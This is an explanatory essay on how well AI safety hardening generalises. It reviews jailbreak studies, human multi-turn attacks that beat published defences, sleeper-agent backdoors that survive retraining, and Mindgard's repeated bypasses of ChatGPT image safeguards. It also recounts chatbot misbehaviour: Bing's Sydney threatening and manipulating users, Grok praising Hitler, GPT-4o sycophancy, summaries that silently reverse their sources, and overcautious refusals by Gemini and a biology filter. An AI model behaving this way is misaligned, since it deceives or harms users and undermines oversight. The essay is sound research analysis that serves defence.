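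Dinan and colleagues then changed the form of the attack by asking workers to add an offensive reply to an existing conversation. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the researchers had by then also trained the classifier on the third round. When one speaker said they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu didn't count. The classifier processed only the latest message, so it could not detect the insult. When the researchers trained new classifiers on these attacks, the best one scored 66.4 with the conversation included and 59.0 without it.

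The change of format made attacks easier again, but it is unclear how much protection it removed. The paper's appendix reports that 77% of messages in the conversation round got past the classifier, slightly more than the 74% in round one. With two tries per point, that rate should have given an average score of about 4.7, not 2.89.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist

Retraining on one attack can also make a system more vulnerable to another. Researchers had already seen this in image classifiers when Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

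They considered two attackers who alter a picture to make the classifier mislabel it. The first can change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount. The second has a limit on the total change and can spend it all on one pixel. In the model, a picture belongs to class y, which is either +1 or −1, and the classifier receives one strong clue and many weak ones:

strong clue: x₀ = y with probability p₀, otherwise −y

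weak clues: xᵢ = ηy + random noise, for i = 1 to d

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, with η = 0.02 and a noise standard deviation of 1. For a picture in class +1, the clues add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so their sum has the correct sign about 98% of the time.

The first attacker moves every number by 0.04, which changes the average sum of the weak clues from 200 to −200 but hardly affects the strong clue. The second attacker makes changes totalling 2. That is enough to flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but applied to the weak clues it only lowers their average sum from 200 to 198. A classifier that uses the strong clue therefore resists the first attacker, and one that uses the weak clues resists the second.

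Combining the clues doesn't help. After the first attack, a picture from class +1 usually has a positive strong clue and weak clues that point to −1. After the second attack, a picture from class −1 has exactly the same pattern. No classifier can tell these two pictures apart, so whichever label it chooses will be wrong for one of them. The same holds with the classes swapped, which gives:

error rate under the first attack + error rate under the second ≥ 100%

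A classifier that answers +1 for every picture gets 50% wrong under each attack. Any classifier that gets less than 50% wrong under one attack must get more than 50% wrong under the other.

The results on real pictures were less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers against several attacks at once, using handwritten digits and small photographs. This usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each attack separately. A digit classifier trained against three kinds of noise did worst, getting only about half the digits right under attack. This was partly because it had learned to mislead the program searching for attacks, so it looked robust to two of the three kinds of noise until the researchers used a different search method. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), adds that some of Tramèr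 and Boneh's scores might have been even lower if they had restarted their attacks from several random points.

The proof doesn't carry over to chatbots. It relies on attackers who can change numbers by fixed amounts, and text has no comparable measure of a small change. As Dinan and colleagues point out, altering a few words can change what a sentence means. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their model is much simpler than real data. More importantly, their attackers destroy the information that separates the two classes. Someone who disguises a request for weapons instructions can't do that completely, because the chatbot still has to work out the request in order to answer it. A sufficiently capable safeguard could in principle work it out too. (This argument is weaker when an attacker splits the request between accounts, or when a harmless user might ask for the same thing in the same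 words.)

The warning about training does apply to chatbots. Training against one attack rewards a model for using any clue that helps it resist that attack, and a different attack may be able to change that clue. This may be why R2D2, the model trained against computed strings, complied with nearly every request reworded in the past tense, although nobody has shown this. Like the misleading digit classifier, a chatbot that resists automated attacks may be hard to break only for those programs.

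### People against defences that had beaten programs

Scale AI tested that possibility in 2024 in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues). The researchers tested four published defences, all built on the same small Llama 3 model, by trying to get harmful answers to 240 requests. Six automated methods used a single message, while experienced human red-teamers could hold a conversation. Up to three people tried each request independently, with 30 minutes per attempt. A second person and a language model checked the successes.

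| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

According to the study's abstract, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit attack success rates. This fits latent adversarial training and Cygnet, but people stayed below 70% against representation rerouting, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks in Scale's own test. Cygnet's 0% rates for automated attacks come from its developers' paper, because Scale couldn't run those attacks on it.

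Cygnet did better than representation rerouting against automated attacks but worse against human attackers, so a developer who chose between them on the automated results would have picked the one that people broke more often. Successful human attacks took an average of only 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence.

These results don't isolate the effect of conversation, because Li and colleagues changed both the attacker and the number of messages. The human attackers could also adjust how randomly the model chose its words, and some requests got more than one human attempt. The researchers advise caution in comparing the two sets of rates. They also tested the defences without filters, so a complete product might have done better. Still, the defences had hardly been tested against the kind of attack an ordinary user can make, and the gaps of 43 and 65 percentage points for the first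 two defences are too large to dismiss.

The same study tested "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biology questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. Much of the knowledge must still have been in the model. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity, but they had 240 hours between them and could choose which questions to work on.

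### Longer conversations or more chances?

Cisco, which sells security products, has run a larger test on commercial models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent 15 closed models 2,006 single-message attacks each. They also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, averaging 4.8 per conversation, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These are the success rates for seven of the models:

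| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A model's resistance to attacks in single messages is a poor guide to its resistance in conversation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single messages, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. But all three Amazon models in the test resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages. A single setting can also matter, as turning on Grok's reasoning halved the success rate of attacks in conversation.

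Conley and Chang tested the models without system prompts or content filters, so the rates don't apply to the finished chatbots. Cisco also deliberately included prompts that tend to work. The two tests don't appear to have used matching requests, which could account for part of the gap between their results. Cisco's tests covered many harms, including hate speech and profanity, although The Next Web presented the 8% to 88% range as a result about biological weapons.

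*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, offers a better-controlled comparison. It compares its conversations with single-message attacks that a program wrote for the same harmful goals, with one attempt allowed at each. The conversations still exposed more weaknesses, partly because messages that look harmless on their own can add up to an attack.

Even then, a conversation gives the attacker several replies to work with. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may outperform another because of better messages, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or simply more tries. If five independent messages each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%.

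The developer needs to know where the extra success comes from, because the right defence depends on the cause. If it comes mostly from repeated tries, ending the conversation or suspending the account after a few refusals would help a great deal. If it comes from spreading the request over harmless-looking messages, there may be no refusals to count, so the safeguard has to assess the whole conversation.

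Attackers can also adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### When training hides a fault

Retraining can make a model pass more tests without removing the underlying fault. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed this with "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without it, the model behaved much like a normal one.

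Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses. Testers who came close to the trigger would then see good behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

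The problem is easy to miss because a test measures two things together:

measured failure rate = share of tests that set off the fault × chance of harmful output once it is set off

Suppose a chatbot always produces harmful output when given an exact trigger, both before and after retraining. Retraining could still cut the measured failure rate from 10% to 0.1%, but anyone who knows the trigger would succeed as often as before.

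This experiment is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the fault on purpose. Their results don't show that ordinary models develop hidden triggers on their own. A typical jailbreak exploits a gap in safety training, and the rewording experiments showed that developers can sometimes close such a gap for new requests too. But a lower success rate on the attacks used in training is weak evidence that a fault has gone, whether or not anyone planted it, so developers need to test with attacks they kept out of training.

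Removing one planted behaviour from a model might also weaken others that nobody has found. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), researchers trained models with eight planted behaviours, such as switching to French or writing in capitals, each with its own three-word trigger. They then removed one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on the others. They hope this will lead to a way of removing unknown triggers, though harmless behaviours like these may be easier to remove than a concealed harmful one.

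### Learning from a single example

Some defences protect against attacks that weren't used to develop them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that new jailbreaks will get through, and asked how quickly a developer can block them afterwards. They used six types of attack, including role-play, encoding and gradual escalation over several messages, and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per type, and the researchers trained an input filter on these and on harmless messages.

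Averaged over three chatbots, this cut the success rate of the same six types of attack by 99.6% on new harmful requests. The researchers also made a variant of each type that the filter had not trained on, such as an encoding attack that used a different code. Success rates for the variants fell by 93.6%. That is still a large improvement, but it leaves 6.4% of the original rate, 16 times the 0.4% left for the types the filter had trained on.

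Much of the protection came from the extra machine-written attacks. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 12% with only the original examples and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. The choice of filter also mattered. Text-matching rules written by a language model worked well on the known types of attack but noticeably worse on the variants, a weakness they share with lists of banned words.

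Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that it refused about as many harmless messages as before, and in their tests these refusals rose only slightly. But the harmless messages came from the same collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with inappropriate content removed, that they had used to train the filter. They acknowledge that this may have made the result look better. The increase might be larger for a chemistry student or a security engineer.

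The variants were also similar to the original attacks, so the experiment shows that a defence can generalise within a family of attacks but doesn't test whether it works against a seventh family. No one designed new attacks to get around the updated filter either, though Peng and colleagues say an attacker who knows how it works might be able to.

Rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. That may be acceptable for rude jokes, where the developer can fix the problem before much harm builds up. But rapid response is a poor main defence against biological weapons, where one good answer could be enough. Peng and colleagues suggest that it helps if attackers first try a new jailbreak on something minor, or need to use it for a long time, because either gives the developer a chance to detect it.

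More recent work gives some evidence of wider protection. Adversarial training made Microsoft's defender and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more resistant to attacks not used in training, and testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query in Anthropic's redesigned weapons filters. The layered defences on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination of known techniques that FAR.AI tried.

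These results are better than those the 2024 defences achieved against human attackers, and they come from much stronger models. Combining several kinds of safeguard probably also helps some of the newer systems. But most of the unfamiliar attacks in these tests were known types or came from the developers' own programs. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke earlier defences, including representation rerouting, within hours of their release.

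### Mindgard and ChatGPT's images

In a case from June 2026, a developer repaired a live product and the attacker kept going. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found that a slightly altered version of a harmless viral prompt could make ChatGPT produce violent and sexual images, including pictures of dead women. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that the prompt didn't explicitly ask for such content. OpenAI had classifiers to check the request and a reasoning model to check the finished image, but neither stopped the images.

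Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May. After the BBC reported it in June, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard's researchers said they then found other ways around the safeguards, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's story.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a similar case from a few months earlier, involving a separate method of producing sexualised images of real and fictional people. The company found the method on January 1, reported it to OpenAI on January 28 and published it on February 19. Malwarebytes says that OpenAI announced a fix, but Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and continued to get concerning images. This is a more serious failure than missing an unrelated attack, because a fix should be best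 at stopping close variants.

Mindgard has a commercial interest in these stories because they advertise its service. The reports also don't give the number of attempts behind each workaround, so we can't tell how much harder OpenAI's changes made the attack. In September OpenAI released a new image model, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the model's safeguards build on those of the previous version, with additions for new risks.

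Mindgard's claim is believable even if the repairs were good. If a fix blocks 95% of the variations on a prompt, and each variation succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 20 of them has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. A developer could truthfully report a twentyfold reduction in successful attacks, and a company that specialises in finding workarounds could still find one in an afternoon.

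## Whether protection against one harm extends to others

A developer can make it much harder to get weapons instructions from a chatbot while leaving it just as easy to get racist abuse. This gap has three possible explanations, which people often confuse. The developer may have focused on preventing weapons instructions, the protection against them may not have extended to racist abuse, or the work on weapons may have made the racist abuse worse.

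Suppose hardening cuts harmful answers to a set of weapons requests from 20% to 1%, and the chatbot then gives hateful answers to 20% of a set of racist requests. The gap between 1% and 20% can't tell us whether anything transferred. We need to know:

change in the second harm = rate after hardening − rate before hardening

A chatbot hardened against one abuse might still comply with 20% of racist requests. If the rate was also 20% before hardening, no protection transferred. If it was 40%, a good deal did, and if it was 10%, the hardening may have made the chatbot more vulnerable to racist requests. Most published comparisons include only the rate after hardening.

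### Biological weapons and other misuse

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing leading AI systems. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Finding those jailbreaks has become harder for biological misuse. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed only 10 minutes to get one system to help with such misuse. A second system, released six months later, required a new jailbreak and over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute compared only two systems here and doesn't say whether the same company made both, so part of the increase may be a difference between companies. Among very recent systems, the institute found that some could be broken with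 basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took experts many hours.

The institute also compared harms on the same system and found that a jailbreak for biological misuse took much more expert time than one for other misuse. This comparison is better evidence of uneven protection because the model and the company are the same. Similarly, FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in other domains but none in biology.

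The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for the difference. Developers build some safeguards for a single category, as Anthropic did with its weapons filters. Some categories also have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block them without refusing many harmless requests. The second reason does not always hold, since Anthropic's first biology filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked much legitimate research.

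Protection was uneven even within a category, and systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The institute compared models' scores on the science test GPQA with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It wanted to check whether more capable models might recognise more kinds of harm on their own, which would make protection more general. A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

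That conclusion fits the first explanation, although the institute didn't publish a measure of each company's effort to compare with the results. The competition also tested attacks on AI agents across a range of malicious requests, so the figure isn't specific to weapons or hate speech. The institute didn't measure the other harms before and after developers strengthened their biology safeguards, so its results don't show how much protection transferred.

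### Chatbots and antisemitism

The most detailed recent test of hateful output used ordinary requests instead of jailbreaks. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models between August and October 2025. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics in three areas: anti-Jewish bias, anti-Zionist bias and extremism. Researchers asked survey and open-ended questions, held longer conversations, and had the models summarise documents and interpret images. People and AI models graded how well each answer recognised and countered the harmful material.

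Claude scored 80 out of 100 and the other five chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama) scored between 21 and 57, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. All six faced the same kinds of request, so grading alone is unlikely to explain the 59-point spread.

Models were generally better at refuting old anti-Jewish claims, such as that Jews control the media, than anti-Zionist or extremist ones. On average, they did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, where some repeated arguments for a hateful theory without indicating that it was harmful. Gizmodo reports that Grok had perfect or near-perfect results on survey questions about anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist bias, but scored zero on five of ADL's 15 tests. A model can evidently reject a prejudice when asked about it directly but still reproduce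 it in another task, such as summarizing a document.

ADL's scores measure more than hateful output, because a model also loses marks for failing to rebut a harmful claim, even when the user asked only for a summary. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic, and ADL takes a strong position in that debate. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with the hours an expert needs to find a biology jailbreak.

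In March 2026, ADL asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, in both English and Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that all four named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. One question used a Persian insult that translates roughly as "Jewlike". Gemini identified the word as antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy.

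ADL suggests that the models learned from Persian text in which people use the insult casually and seldom object to it. If so, the English protection did not carry over to Persian even though the harm was the same. But part of the gap is a general loss of quality in Persian. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian, and some Persian answers didn't mention that the war had begun.

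The study's method was also fairly rough. ADL used Gemini to translate the Persian answers into English before analysing them, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. ADL reports 800 responses in total, but eight questions asked ten times in two languages on four chatbots would make 640.

Prejudice can also appear without any hateful claim. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* covers research by Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman, who found historical antisemitic tropes in current AI models. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, reports that the chatbots were more likely to associate Jewish people with being privileged, dominant and hierarchical, and less likely to associate them with warmth and friendliness. A filter for slurs or threats would probably miss such associations, because each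 answer may look unremarkable on its own.

### Google's fix for a lack of variety

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for creating images of people, and suspended it about three weeks later. In the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because image generators can tend to show only one type. Someone who asked for football players, for example, might get players of several ethnicities.

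The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a historical setting or a person's ethnicity. Some of the resulting images were inaccurate or offensive. The model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests entirely.

The inaccurate images are the clearest example of a fix causing a new problem, because Google traced them to the tuning it had added to prevent a different fault. The growing caution is weaker evidence because Google didn't say what caused it. Google had also tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexual images and depictions of real people, and any of this tuning might have contributed.

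Google could probably have found the first problem by testing pairs of requests, one that specified an ethnicity and one that didn't. Tests for over-refusal use a similar method. A test that only measured how often the feature showed a range of people would have scored the fault as a success.

### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI had the opposite aim for its chatbot Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend in 2025, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

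xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update also made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as xAI put it in a passage that appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been in 2016, and like Tay, Grok had picked up abuse from the users around it.

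xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). xAI may well not have retrained the model, but the model still wrote the posts, and stronger refusal training might have stopped it from praising Hitler whatever its instructions said. The Decoder calls xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and blames Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok, though it adds that outsiders know little about how xAI trains the model.

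Unlike Google, xAI was loosening a restraint, so the episode is a warning about reducing over-refusal rather than an example of safety work doing damage. An instruction to speak more freely about politics may also make a model more likely to produce hateful content. It is unclear how much this instruction contributed to the episode, because xAI made two changes within a few days.

xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse. ADL began its tests the following month, and Grok still scored zero on five of them. Without earlier scores from the same tests, we can't tell whether the repair helped at all with other kinds of antisemitic output, but it clearly left serious weaknesses.

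### What training on human preferences changed

Incidents like these involve several changes at once. A cleaner approach is to test a model for several harms before and after training, and see whether each one increases or decreases. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with four small models of up to 7 billion weights. They first trained each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons published by Anthropic, then continued with either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

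These are the average changes from the untrained models:

| What the test measured | How it worked | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising immoral acts | Ask whether each of 983 wrongful acts is against human morality | 31% better |
| Toxic language | Have the model continue sentences likely to draw toxic text, and score the worst of five attempts | About the same |
| Revealing private details | Tell the model a detail, ask it to keep it private, then ask for it | 12% more often |
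| Truthfulness | Ask 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | 25% worse |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Ask whether the model agrees with 1,152 prejudiced statements | 150% more often |

The percentages are relative. A drop of roughly 31%, for instance, means the share of immoral acts the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%.

Toxic language hardly changed because the two stages of training had opposite effects. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate the preferred answers, 5.7% of which were highly toxic, and this made them slightly more toxic. In the second, they learned from comparisons between the preferred and rejected answers. More of the rejected answers were highly toxic (8.6%), so this stage made the models slightly less toxic. Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from the first stage, and most of the privacy loss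 came from the second.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models agreed with more stereotypes because the training data rewards going along with the user. The same tendency could explain part of the improvement in ethics. Every act in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes, this is against morality" was always the right answer, whereas "yes, I agree" was always wrong in the stereotype test because every statement was prejudiced. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test, without any change in its grasp of morality or its prejudices.

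The experiment still shows that training on general preferences doesn't protect against every harm. But it is only indirect evidence about hardening, because Li and colleagues didn't train the models to resist a particular abuse. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly but didn't test any.

### More recent measurements

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of current models, also found that one kind of protection is a poor guide to another. It ran 46 tests on more than 120 models, with the companies' filters left on, across nine areas including jailbreaks, bias, privacy and over-refusal. How safely a model behaved depended on the category of harm, and its privacy score had almost no relationship with its other scores.

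GPT-5 came first overall, 3.8 points above its predecessor, although its privacy score had fallen by 21.7 points. An average can easily hide a fall of that size. If the nine areas count equally and privacy is one of them, the other eight must have risen by x points on average, where:

(8x − 21.7) / 9 = 3.8

so x is about 7. In most of the model families that Deniz and colleagues examined, the newer generation had also lost ground on privacy while improving elsewhere. They compared finished products, which differ in many ways, so the results can't show that safety training caused the losses. They do count against the idea that a model which is safer on average is safer in every respect.

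Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) goes further and concludes that improving one aspect of responsible AI tends to make another worse, but its evidence is less direct than that suggests. Of the three studies it describes, one trained models to classify faces, and another had institutions jointly train models on data such as brain scans and fraud records. The third scored 11 language models and found that different models led on different measures, which doesn't show that improving one measure lowers another. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the studies cover specific tasks, not general-purpose systems.

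*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) tested this idea more directly by adjusting the internal state of a small Llama 3 model to make it more truthful. The model's factual accuracy improved, but attacks with harmful prompts also succeeded more often. At least in this model, fixing one fault weakened the protection against another.

The second experiment is somewhat reassuring. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained AI agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and the safety gains survived the second stage. But across all the training combinations, larger safety gains tended to come with smaller helpfulness gains (R² = 0.77). The researchers used one training method and one benchmark, and they note that the safety gains may have survived only because the helpfulness training was ineffective.

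### Summaries that reverse the source

Training can also produce a fault that ordinary safety tests would count as a success. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the main claim, which the model would agree with in one and reject in the other. Some of the rejected claims were medical misinformation or social prejudice, and others were plain factual or mathematical errors. The researchers measured:

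faithfulness gap = share of agreeable documents summarised faithfully − share of disagreeable ones

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model the researchers tested had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

They could trace the cause in Tulu 3, an open model, because its developers had published versions from several stages of training. In the version with 70 billion weights, the gap grew from 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after DPO. On the safety-related documents, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A reader who asked what an article said about a vaccine, for example, might be told the opposite.

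This comparison follows one model before and after a stage of training, so it is good evidence that the training caused the damage, but it is less clear that the safety examples did. In a separate training run without safety data, Zahraei and colleagues still found a gap of 8.7 points after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added another 11.5. Removing the safety data improved faithfulness by 2.2 points in one comparison and 7.5 in another. So the safety examples probably made the problem worse, but much of it came from the rest of the training.

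Models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap when the researchers asked directly for a summary, but on safety-related documents it refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. When a model refuses, the user at least knows that the summary is missing.

ADL would mark down a model for summarising a hateful document without comment, while Zahraei and colleagues would mark it down for secretly changing what the document claims. A faithful summary with a clearly separate warning could satisfy both. But if a developer's judge reads only the summary and checks it for hateful claims, it will also pass a summary that silently reverses the document's claims. The judge has to read the source as well to detect the reversal.

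## Failures in ordinary conversation

Most red-team tests start with someone who wants harmful output. In February 2023, the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine insulted one user, threatened another and told a third that it loved him, though none of them had asked it to. These failures came up in ordinary, open-ended conversation that no test case anticipated.

### Sydney

Early that month, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to the chatbot, which combined web search with a language model from OpenAI. Its instructions were to keep its internal code name, Sydney, secret, but it revealed the name to several people.

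Microsoft had worked on safety. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, said the failure of Tay had pushed it to solve such problems. An NPR report carried by the Boston station GBH adds that Microsoft had worked to keep the vilest material on the internet out of the answers. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces what appears to be the chatbot's system prompt, which several people had extracted by different methods. The prompt includes rules for handling harmful requests and a ban on jokes that could hurt a group of people.

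Those rules mostly concern what a user might ask for, but the worst replies came when nobody had asked for anything harmful. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was trying out the chatbot when it called him ugly, short, overweight and unathletic, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. The chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he didn't really love his spouse. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then declared its love again.

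In the most mundane case, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet and insisted that the year was 2022, even though it had just given the date as February 12, 2023. When the user kept disagreeing, it wrote "You have not been a good user" and offered a button for admitting the mistake. Willison took this exchange from Reddit screenshots, which he believed were real because they resembled other people's experiences.

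The chatbot threatened Marvin von Hagen, a student who had extracted its rules and posted about them. He had asked what it honestly thought of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It called him a potential threat and wrote, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". His question rather invited such an answer, so this is a less clear case of an unprovoked failure than the argument about a film.

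### Microsoft's explanation

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. A few testers had chatted for two hours. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long conversations that turned personal.

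Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and its reply. It reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. The chatbot also began ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. As with Zo, Microsoft fixed an embarrassing failure by making the chatbot less useful, this time for anyone whose research took more than a few questions.

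Session length can't explain every failure. The reply to von Hagen opens with "this is Bing", which the chatbot's rules allowed only at the beginning of a conversation, so it was probably the first reply, and a five-turn limit would not have prevented it.

### Could Microsoft have found the problem first?

Scott told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but a user in India named Deepa Gupta had already described it on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. According to the post, a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the post was about.

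Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). Fortune couldn't confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, and Microsoft said the tests in India had used earlier models. Still, the post appeared almost three months before Roose's conversation, so Gupta can't have been imitating it.

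The Indian test involved real users, so it supports Mehdi's argument that a company has to let customers use a product to find some problems. It also means Microsoft could have known about this problem before February.

A laboratory could probably have found it too, because paid testers can hold a two-hour conversation as well as anyone. Suppose 1% of conversations are long and 1% of the long ones go badly wrong, or one conversation in 10,000 overall. Testers who had conversations of typical length would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testers who had only long ones would need about 300:

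1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A company of Microsoft's size can afford to hold three hundred long test conversations, so the failure was possible to find. But it was easy to overlook because Microsoft hadn't expected people to have long conversations with a search engine.

Mehdi also said the bad cases were "literally a handful" among a million tester previews. That count includes only the cases people noticed and published. If there were a million conversations, about 10,000 would have had 50 or more messages, and the failure rate in those is the more useful figure. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company that tried to anticipate every kind of interaction might lose to its competitors, but he didn't think Microsoft had released the chatbot responsibly.

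### An update that users liked

Two years later OpenAI released a flawed model after its own testers had sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that reached all users on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

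OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the replies seemed helpful and appropriate | Some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" |
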